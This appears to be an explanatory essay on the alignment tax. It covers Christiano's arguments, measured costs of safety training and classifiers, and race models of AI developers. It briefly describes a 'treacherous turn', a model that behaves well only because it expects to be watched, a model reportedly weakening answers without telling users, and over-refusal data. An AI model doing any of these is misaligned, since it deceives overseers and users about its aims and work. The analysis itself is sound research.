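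A safety measure that slows every later improvement is much more damaging than one that reduces capability once. Suppose a careful developer and its rival start with equal capability. In one case, the careful developer loses 10% of its capability once and then grows as fast as its rival. In the other, it loses nothing at first but grows 10% more slowly, so it completes nine doublings while its rival completes ten. The table shows the careful developer's share of their combined capability.

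| Doublings completed by the rival | After a single 10% loss | With growth 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 33% |
| 50 | 47% | 3% |

If the careful developer loses 10% of its capability once, it always has 0.9 times as much as its rival, so their shares of the total stay at 47% and 53%. If it instead grows 10% more slowly, it is one doubling behind by the time its rival has doubled ten times, with half the rival's capability and a third of the total. After fifty doublings it is five behind and has one thirty-second as much as its rival. Slower growth becomes worse than the single loss after about one and a half doublings.

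Fifty doublings multiply capability by about a quadrillion, and physical limits might well stop the rival before then and let the slower developer catch up. The calculation also leaves out copying, which helps whoever is behind. But the difference between a third and almost a half appears after only ten doublings. Ten doublings would take five to ten years at Christiano's rate, and much less if AI speeds up its own development.

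A six-month safety review before a single release reduces the level of capability. Requiring people to approve every experiment that a company's AI researchers run slows the growth of capability, because each experiment helps produce the next improvement. An aligned model that costs 10% more to run could have either effect. The developer may only earn a bit less from customers, but if it relies on the model for its own research or reinvests most of its profits, its capability will also grow more slowly.

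Yudkowsky's estimate of 50% more development time would be a very heavy tax if it applied to each new generation of AI. A careful developer would complete about 6.7 doublings while its rival completed ten, and would end up with 9% of their combined total. If the estimate applied only to the first AGI, the loss would depend on how many doublings fitted into the delay.

A tax on growth does much less damage if it shrinks over time. Suppose the careful developer grows 10% more slowly during its rival's first doubling, 5% more slowly during the second, 2.5% during the third, and so on. It loses no more than a fifth of a doubling in total, however long the race continues, and keeps a share of about 47%. If the tax falls more slowly, to 5% in the second doubling, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, the developer keeps losing ground, but its share is still 42% after fifty doublings and would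 take more than 12,000 to fall to a third.

Christiano set a similar standard in 2017, when he said he would count an alignment method as a success if the proportion of resources it needed fell towards zero as AI became more powerful. This standard makes sense if developers face the tax again with every improvement, though it looks too strict if the tax applies only once.

### How competitive AI could preserve people's influence

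People who use an aligned system may not keep their share of influence, even if the system is as capable as an unaligned one. Christiano thinks they might because of the strategy-stealing assumption, which he described in 2019. He took the name from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move and then use the same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

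Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and unaligned AI. He assumed that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence, such as money, energy or computing power, is useful for many different goals.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide themselves into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI, and every group could copy what the AI does. None of the hundred competitors would have an advantage, so people should expect to end up with 99% of the influence. They could do even better by working together to shut the AI down. In the interview, Christiano had similarly guessed that if 10% of AI systems were aligned, people would get roughly 10% of the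 value they would get if all were aligned. He thought powerful AI systems could usually work out who was likely to win a war and divide resources accordingly without fighting it.

Copying works only if people's AI systems can carry out the strategy as well as the unaligned AI can. If aligned systems are 10% less capable, people's share in the example falls only from 99% to 98.9%. If aligned systems grow 10% more slowly, people's share is still 98% after ten of the unaligned AI's doublings, but 76% after fifty and 9% after a hundred. Starting with a large majority gives people a long time to fix the problem, but they eventually lose that majority if their systems keep growing more slowly.

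Under the assumption, people also keep only the share of influence they already have. If one unaligned system suddenly gained 99% of the world's resources, people who copied its strategy perfectly would keep 1%. Christiano therefore needs takeoff to be gradual enough that no single unaligned system gets so far ahead, and the alignment tax to be small enough that people can keep up afterwards.

Christiano wanted to be able to argue that a particular alignment method would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. He did not claim to have proved the assumption, and much of the discussion was about ways it might fail. One is that people want to enjoy some of their resources now, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic competition. One reader answered that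 even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

The same reader worried that an AI which respects its user's wishes will also respect mistaken ones. A person may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to ask for it, while an unaligned AI isn't limited by what its user understands. Christiano replied that he imagined the user asking the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company, rather than ordering it to "start a car company". The AI would use everything it knew to do that. This approach makes the aligned system more competitive, but it also gives the AI much more responsibility for working out what the user would want after thinking it over. The reader was not convinced that Christiano had explained how an AI could do this safely.

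Christiano accepted that the assumption could also fail because people might hand their resources to an unaligned system when it seemed like a good idea at the time. Some values may themselves be a competitive disadvantage. A group that cares only about growth may outcompete one that stops to reflect or to prevent suffering, even if both have perfectly aligned AI, so removing the alignment tax would not help.

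### What came first

Christiano was already asking for competitive alignment methods in posts he wrote between 2015 and 2017, before he published *Takeoff speeds*. This suggests that a belief in slow takeoff was not what led him to treat safety as a manageable cost. In one of the posts, Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he described his goal as minimizing the gap between how well AI can serve our values and how well it can serve other values, which is very close to the later definition of the alignment tax. He wrote that a method that made future AI 1% harder to deploy "would seem great", but he did not want one that depended on researchers making unknown discoveries each time AI improved.

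He used self-driving cars to explain the difference. Suppose a developer trains a car to copy an expert human driver. When the car in front brakes, a human takes a few hundred milliseconds to respond, so the car learns the same delay. The car will brake late however good the learning system becomes. A car trained directly to avoid crashes and give a smooth ride can learn to respond at once. Imitation might work well at first, but the developer who uses it falls further behind as AI improves.

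Christiano was fairly optimistic even then. He guessed that developers would probably learn to make AI do what they wanted by the time they could make it do anything very impressive, in which case no special work on alignment would be needed. He worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

By 2017 Christiano was asking for alignment methods to be secure, competitive and scalable. He gave two reasons for insisting on competitiveness. The first was that researchers can often tell whether a method is likely to put its users at a disadvantage, but find it very hard to predict how large the disadvantage will be, so they can easily persuade themselves that it will be small. The second was that nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone. He expected society to be willing to pay *some* cost for alignment, but thought a higher cost would make coordination harder. So two years before the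 talk, he already had the idea of paying the tax while trying to reduce it.

He also thought it quite likely that powerful AI would arrive during or after a period of acceleration, when people would have less time to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky, whom he credited with the idea of the tax, expected a fast takeoff. People can therefore agree on the size of the alignment tax while disagreeing completely about what will happen to a developer that pays it. The arguments for gradual progress gave a reason to think such a developer could survive.

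Tom Adamczewski described the wider change in a 2019 essay written at the Future of Humanity Institute. As Adamczewski read it, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on a discontinuity for three claims: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that an AI would probably make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while weak and turning against people once strong enough. Christiano and Grace dropped the discontinuity but still saw alignment as the main source of risk. In their version, misaligned AI systems spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their importance.

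Shah, summarizing Adamczewski's essay, noticed that this changes which gap in ability matters. One AI has to be far ahead of the next most capable AI to dominate the world, but human values can fade as long as AI systems in general are far ahead of people. Even if no developer gained a decisive advantage, people could still lose control because none of the developers had paid for alignment. Gradual progress therefore makes it safer for a developer to pay the tax, but people are still in danger if every developer refuses.

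Shah was not satisfied with the obvious reply that people would notice the misalignment while AI was still weak and fix it. He thought early misalignment might be easy to see but still hard to fix, and that people would keep using the systems because they were "aligned enough" to be useful. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning AGI research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. This commenter was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but was less sure the shorter the takeoff.

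Adamczewski observed that people had made the newer arguments in much less detail than the old one, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a particular researcher. One commenter added that many of those who worried about a discontinuity had thought it likely enough to prepare for, but never more likely than not.

Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A developer that accepts that figure and has a lead of less than six months would risk a large loss by delaying six months. It would lose 29% of its capability if takeoff is gradual and capability doubles every year, and everything if takeoff is fast. Its expected loss is about 53%, nearly two thirds of which comes from the possibility of a fast takeoff.

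## How large is the alignment tax where it has been measured?

Researchers began measuring the alignment tax on language models in 2021. At one extreme, safety training cut a model's score on reasoning tests by about half. At the other, the tax was negative, because people preferred an aligned model to an unaligned one that was more than a hundred times its size.

Christiano used "alignment tax" to mean the cost of making an AI try to do what people want. Most measurements cover something narrower, the cost of making an AI refuse dangerous requests. Refusal protects more against people who misuse the AI than against an AI with aims of its own. Many papers call both costs a "safety tax".

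Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is any ability the model loses compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

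These forms of the alignment tax affect a race differently. A delay directly reduces a developer's lead, but a rich developer may be able to pay development costs without falling behind. A loss of performance lasts as long as the model is in use.

Leike suggested measuring lost ability by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. Suppose it can catch up by making several attempts at a task and keeping the best. If it needs two attempts at every task, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at one task in ten, it does 1.3 times as much work, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, which counts all four attempts rather than only the three extra ones.) Researchers more often report a drop in test scores, which is easier to measure but harder to convert into extra computing.

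### Early language models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very mild form of alignment, in which they gave models of different sizes a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, so that it would not take up space in the model's input. This made small models worse at some tests but did not harm the performance of large ones. Sample conversations unrelated to the task probably distract small models, while large ones can ignore them.

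The result was encouraging because it suggested that the tax might shrink as models grew. But a prompt changes a model much less than the training that companies soon adopted.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's own. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions to reward the first. InstructGPT was better at doing what people asked but did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation.

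A model can lose earlier skills because training changes the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that store them, and it can still earn a high reward for its answers while its translation gets worse. To reduce these losses, OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, so that each change also had to keep the model good at predicting ordinary text. Leike reports that this removed most but not all of the losses.

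Lin and colleagues also found that training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model. It reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

### Reasoning models

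Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding safety training to such a model as the final step in building it. Their main example was s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen that other researchers had taught to reason.

The reasoning training had raised the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 41% to 63%. It had also made the model much less safe. When Huang and colleagues asked it 1,000 harmful questions, it gave harmful answers to 17% of them before the training and 60% after.

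They then trained the model on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times, and compared two kinds of example. In DirectRefusal, a short stock thought is followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, created by Jiang and colleagues, the model reasons at length before answering. Training on DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers to less than 1%, but the average test score fell to 32%, lower than before the model had learned to reason. On the AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the model solved four, down from 12. Training on SafeChain left the average at 56%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions.

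*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance does not fall. s1.1-32B lost 31 percentage points (49% of its original score) after safety training with DirectRefusal, and 7 points (11%) with SafeChain.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built on the same version of Qwen. The table gives each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, followed by the percentage of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

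| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 / 60.4 | 35.35 / 0.8 | 51.52 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 / 50.7 | 40.40 / 6.3 | 54.55 / 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 / 29.5 | 34.85 / 1.2 | 41.41 / 30.5 |

DirectRefusal always worked, but it lowered accuracy by at least 14 points each time. SafeChain was much less predictable. It lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by eight points without making the model any safer. With DeepSeek32B, accuracy fell by only one point, about two questions on the test, but the model still gave most of its harmful answers.

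Jiang and colleagues reported that training on SafeChain could make models safer and improve their reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues later concluded the opposite, though their DeepSeek32B result is close to the earlier finding. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples harm reasoning less when they resemble what the model would have written anyway.

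The length of the reasoning in the training examples does not seem to determine how much ability a model loses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. DirectRefusal may have reduced ability so much because the reasoning in its examples was all alike, which could have taught the model to stop reasoning on every task.

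A company would probably lose less reasoning ability than Huang and colleagues measured. They trained on safety examples alone, without mixing in mathematics problems to preserve the model's reasoning, although OpenAI had found that kind of mixing effective in 2022. DeepSeek described the last stage of R1's training as improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. The test of harmfulness is also crude. One question counted as harmful asked for a Spanish swear word, so part of the measured gain in safety came from a refusal that many users would find silly.

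Several groups have since tried to lower the tax. Some build safety examples that draw on what the model already knows about safety, and others leave the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged. *SAVeR$^2$*, from November 2026, first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that pass automatic checks. This continued work suggests that the tax has not disappeared, but the differences in the table show that its size depends heavily on the training recipe.

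### Filters that watch the model

A developer can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block those that would help someone make weapons, such as chemical or biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the guarded model. They also raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260.

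Christiano suggested that the cost of a given AI ability halves every six to twelve months. At that rate, a developer whose model costs 23.7% more to run is two to four months behind on price, which is a substantial part of a six-month lead.

Anthropic's next version was far cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared it with the older system and with two designs they tried along the way:

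| System | Extra computing, relative to the older system | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads answers together with requests | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produced while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed only 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so checking most conversations took almost no computation. Testers found the new system harder to break than the old one, so the savings did not come from weaker protection.

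If the older system added 23.7% overhead, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which agrees with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. By the earlier conversion, a 1% overhead puts a developer three to five days behind on price.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the newer comparison, the older system refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the fall about a third. Two of the newer system's predecessors refused even less.

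An average refusal rate also doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across users. If a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, but every refusal falls on the same 1% of users, those users will have one in twenty of their requests refused, assuming they send a typical number. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes an extreme case. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its classifiers redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Biologists therefore lost most of the benefit of the new model, while programmers who never mentioned biology were unaffected.

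In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted biology from dangerous biology, which reduced these handovers by about 85%. In Leike's terms, Anthropic had accepted a heavy performance tax on one group of customers to release the model before finishing the safeguards. Waiting to finish them would have imposed a time-to-deployment tax on everyone instead.

Customers may object to a restriction even when it affects very few requests. Fable 5 also limited its help with AI development, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But Fortune (2026) reported that the model could deliberately weaken an answer without telling the user. Critics thought a tool should either do what someone asks or say that it won't. If users cannot tell which answers are weaker, they may come to doubt far more than 0.03% of them.

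Monitoring disrupts users less than blocking, because a false alarm need not interrupt anyone. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation straight after responding. This takes little computing, since the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. With Fable 5, the method caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If every flag led to a refusal, that 1% error rate would be 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers. It is much easier to accept when a flag only alerts human reviewers, though this kind of monitoring may catch misuse only after the model has helped.

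### Leaving dangerous material out of training

When a developer publishes its model's parameters, filters are of little use because anyone can run the model without them. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead removed security-related material from two stages of the model's training and kept general programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open release to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further.

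According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the effect by asking models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each task. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

The tax is any loss, caused by the removal, of abilities that Moonshot wanted to keep. It doesn't include the 9.5-point difference, which Moonshot intended. Measuring the tax would require comparing the same two versions on ordinary programming. The released model's scores suggest that any loss there was small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the removal does make the model less useful to people looking for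 flaws in their own software, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether they mean to exploit it or repair it.

Moonshot also gained little safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks. So further training would have added 57 points, and leaving out the security material removed about a sixth of that gain. That reduction was just enough to put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%.

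Moonshot did not set out to teach its model to hack. Maier explains that the ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks among the many others the model was trained on. The alignment tax is small if a developer removes only material that is obviously about security, but much of what remains useful to a hacker is ordinary programming skill. The tax would probably rise steeply if Moonshot tried to get back to 33%.

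Anthropic seems to have combined the two approaches in Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training, and it hands suspicious requests to a weaker model less often than with Fable 5. The developer of a less dangerous model can use looser filters, so losing one narrow skill may spare many users unnecessary refusals.

### Money and time

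Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost about 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Computing was a small part of this. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model from GPT-3 took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3 itself. Most of the remaining cost was for people and software.

Much of that expense does not depend on the model's size. Suppose a model costs $10 million to develop and $1 million to align. If its successor costs $100 million to develop and needs the same alignment work, the development tax falls from 10% to 1%. Leike added that companies tend to put more effort into aligning larger models, because they have more money at stake, so the percentage will not fall that fast.

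Choosing a safety dataset to save a little training time can also leave a model much worse at reasoning. On eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, Huang and colleagues needed ten minutes to train s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and 15 minutes on SafeChain. The model's average reasoning score was 24 points higher after training on SafeChain.

Time is harder to save, because many of the steps have to happen in order. OpenAI collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, collected rankings, trained the reward model, trained InstructGPT against it, and then asked people to evaluate the result. Most steps needed some repetition and debugging. Leike reports that this took about nine months for GPT-3, but that by late 2022 OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. A nine-month delay would have used up a developer's six-month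 lead, while a three-month delay would have left half of it.

A very high performance tax may be affordable if the aligned system isn't for sale. Leike considered using AI to do the alignment research for each new generation of models. Suppose this research would cost 1% as much as developing the new generation if an unaligned AI did it. If an aligned AI needs eleven times as much computing to do the same work, a tax of 1,000%, the research would still cost only 11% as much as development. That may be affordable once, but the costs could compound if the new generation inherits a similar tax.

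### When people prefer the aligned system

Leike argued that the tax on usefulness had been "quite significantly negative" for most purposes. A model that only continues text is awkward to use because it isn't trained to help, and it may follow a question with more questions. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar size. In tests on real users' prompts, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though GPT-3's prompt included examples to show it what to do.

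Running a model 135 times as large is much more expensive, so alignment was worth a great deal of computing here. Test scores did not measure this benefit. InstructGPT could score lower than GPT-3 on a translation test and still be the product that people wanted, so a study that reports only lost points may find a cost where there was a net gain. The definition in *SAVeR$^2$* counts any improvement as a tax of zero, so it cannot show a gain.

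*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could fall below zero, contrary to the common assumption that zero is the best possible outcome. If some part of alignment makes a system more useful, competition will encourage developers to do more of it, even without an agreement or a moral motive. Christiano's trade-off between effectiveness and safety would then disappear for that part.

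But the evidence for a negative tax is mostly about following instructions. Leike noted that the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 left out content restrictions, which could make a product worse by causing it to refuse legitimate requests. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both became more widely used than DALL·E 2, though they also differed from it in other ways.

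Anthropic's recent customers have reacted in much the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through programmes for trusted users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Customers want a model that does what they ask, but they gain little from one that prevents *other* people from doing harm. The market therefore rewards developers for the first and leaves them to bear most of the cost of the second.

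### The price of being sure

The low figures come from methods that companies were willing to use. Sharma and colleagues wanted a filter that was cheap enough to run and rarely annoyed legitimate users. Their early prototype refused far more requests, so they improved it before judging it practical. A company would probably abandon a method that halved a model's usefulness before anyone published its overhead on real traffic. An average of the published taxes would therefore underestimate the tax for aligning a system as thoroughly as possible.

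A tax can also be low because the training changed very little. DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, the smallest loss in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but it still gave harmful answers to 42% of the harmful questions. A developer who chose a method only by the size of its tax would have picked SafeChain.

Harmful answers are easy to count, but the count doesn't show why a model avoids them. Two models could get the same test scores and refuse the same requests, one because it shares its developer's aims and the other because it expects someone to be checking. Their measured alignment taxes would be identical. To tell them apart, the developer would need evidence about how each behaves when it believes nobody is looking, or about what goes on inside it. Gathering that evidence could take a long time, and unfavorable evidence might force the developer to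 discard a finished model. Neither the delay nor the loss of the model would appear in a classifier's overhead or a drop in test scores.

Every method whose alignment tax researchers have measured also depends on someone recognizing a bad answer. People ranked InstructGPT's answers, and Anthropic's classifiers learned from written rules about what is harmful. In Christiano's particle accelerator example, nobody can follow the argument for the design, so there is no reliable ranking to train on.

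Leike warned that at some point the same techniques would no longer align more capable models, and that people would need AI to help them judge work too difficult for them to evaluate alone. OpenAI had cut its delay from nine months to three by reusing data and code from InstructGPT, but much of that would be useless for a system whose answers people cannot rank. The developer would have to build and test new methods while its competitors kept going, and we cannot estimate how long that would take from the three-month delay.

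## Will competing developers pay the tax?

If AI improves gradually, a developer can pay the alignment tax and survive, but it may still prefer not to. It bears the whole cost of its precautions, while everyone, including rivals that took no precautions, benefits from the lower risk.

Suppose two developers each have a project worth 100, and making a project safe costs 10. Each developer that skips this work adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both lose everything. The table shows what a developer can expect to end up with.

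| | Rival pays for safety | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 90 | 84.6 |
| Developer skips | 94 | 88 |

The careful developer's 84.6 is 94% of 90, because its rival's carelessness has a 6% chance of destroying its project too. A developer gains 4 by skipping safety work if its rival does the work, and 3.4 if its rival also skips it. So both skip it, and each ends up with 88 instead of the 90 it would have had if both had done the work.

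If the tax falls from 10 to 5, a developer whose rival pays gets 95 by paying and 94 by skipping. If the rival skips, the developer gets 89.3 by paying and 88 by skipping. Both developers now pay out of self-interest, without having to trust each other.

A developer will always pay the tax out of self-interest if it is below 6, the expected damage that the developer's carelessness does to its own project. Between about 6.4 and 12, both developers are better off if both pay, but neither will pay alone. Christiano's two remedies are research, which can bring the tax below 6, and an agreement, which can lead developers to pay as much as 12.

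These figures leave out the public's losses. If the public would also lose 1,000 in the disaster, two careless developers would cause a total expected loss of 144, so it would be worth having each of them pay up to 72. Even developers that cooperated perfectly would refuse to pay more than 12 each.

### What second place is worth

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can choose any level of safety. The version in which every team knows the others' capabilities is probably closest to today's industry, since the leading developers publish test scores for most models they release. The most capable team always wins this race, but it is only as careful as its lead allows. If it leads by Δ, it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At that level, the runner-up has nothing to gain by taking more risk to overtake it.

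Enmity can also stand for how much a developer loses by coming second. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1. The chance of disaster is then:

| Value to a team of a rival's success | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*e* = 1) | 67% | 83% |
| 80% of its own success (*e* = 0.2) | 19% | 39% |

Christiano thinks a developer a few months behind keeps most of its customers, which puts it nearer the bottom row. That reduces the risk by more than half, but the race still isn't safe, and a race among five teams is still about twice as dangerous as a race between two.

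Extra rivals can occasionally make disaster less likely. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if capabilities range up to 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% if they range up to 5. In the second case, capability matters much more than corner-cutting, so only the weakest teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

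Teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities of up to 2, both teams choose complete safety if they have no such knowledge. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

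Other models support different advice. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which publishing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in a very hostile race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. Neither result alone is a good enough reason to tell companies to publish or hide their progress.

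### Developers may spend cheaper safety on speed

In the two-developer example, a lower tax makes both developers safe because they can only pay it or skip it. Real developers can also respond to a lower tax by building more powerful systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a scenario in which every company learns of a breakthrough that lets them align many AI systems cheaply, yet a few years later their systems are as risky as before.

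The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Suppose a company is willing to accept a 6% chance of disaster, and its current system carries that risk. If researchers halve the risk of every possible system, the company could keep its system and face a 3% risk, or build a more powerful one that brings the risk back to 6%. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit despite this effect, but competition makes the problem worse for AI because a company that stays at 3% may lose to one that doesn't.

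An important exception in the model available in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a company that is already building the most powerful system it can. It can't use a safety improvement to increase performance, so it keeps the whole reduction in risk. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies are reckless. If they are fairly careful and have been limiting performance, a small improvement may only encourage them to build more powerful systems, and only a large one is sure to make them safer. Modeling Cooperation found that a safety improvement could even increase the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that it thought very unlikely to hold in practice.

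Training on human feedback may be an example of this. It makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. But the companies might have released those models anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit they gave up.

Jensen and colleagues built a related model to ask how the price of computing affects safety. They cite Christiano for the idea of a safety tax. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety:

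- Performance: *p* = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^β
- Safety: *s* = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are constants, α and β determine how quickly extra computing helps, and θ is the size of the tax. If θ is high, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe. If θ is zero or negative, there may be no tax, as with self-driving cars that nobody would buy unless they were safe.

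If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all spending improves the odds by 19% when θ is 0.5 but worsens them by 29% when θ is 2. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive computing makes the outcome safer only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. So the effect of cheap chips on safety depends on how fast the tax rises with capability.

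They also asked what happens if someone subsidizes a single developer's computing. A large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety, but a small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually improves the outcome. Helping one that is only somewhat more worried often makes things worse, which is a problem for people who support a company because it seems a little more careful than the others.

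In this model the winner takes the entire prize, so the model probably exaggerates the pressure on developers if progress is gradual. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable AI systems. The models are most useful for showing when lower taxes, more information or help for careful developers can backfire.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have begun to account for the two-developer problem in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, but Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026).

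The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to more kinds of misuse. But it recommends that the industry make such models secure enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal them or get around their safeguards. It says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

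An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay development because of where its competitors stand. Its promises apply to "highly capable" models, a term meant to match the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic announced in November that it had met.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
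| Strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

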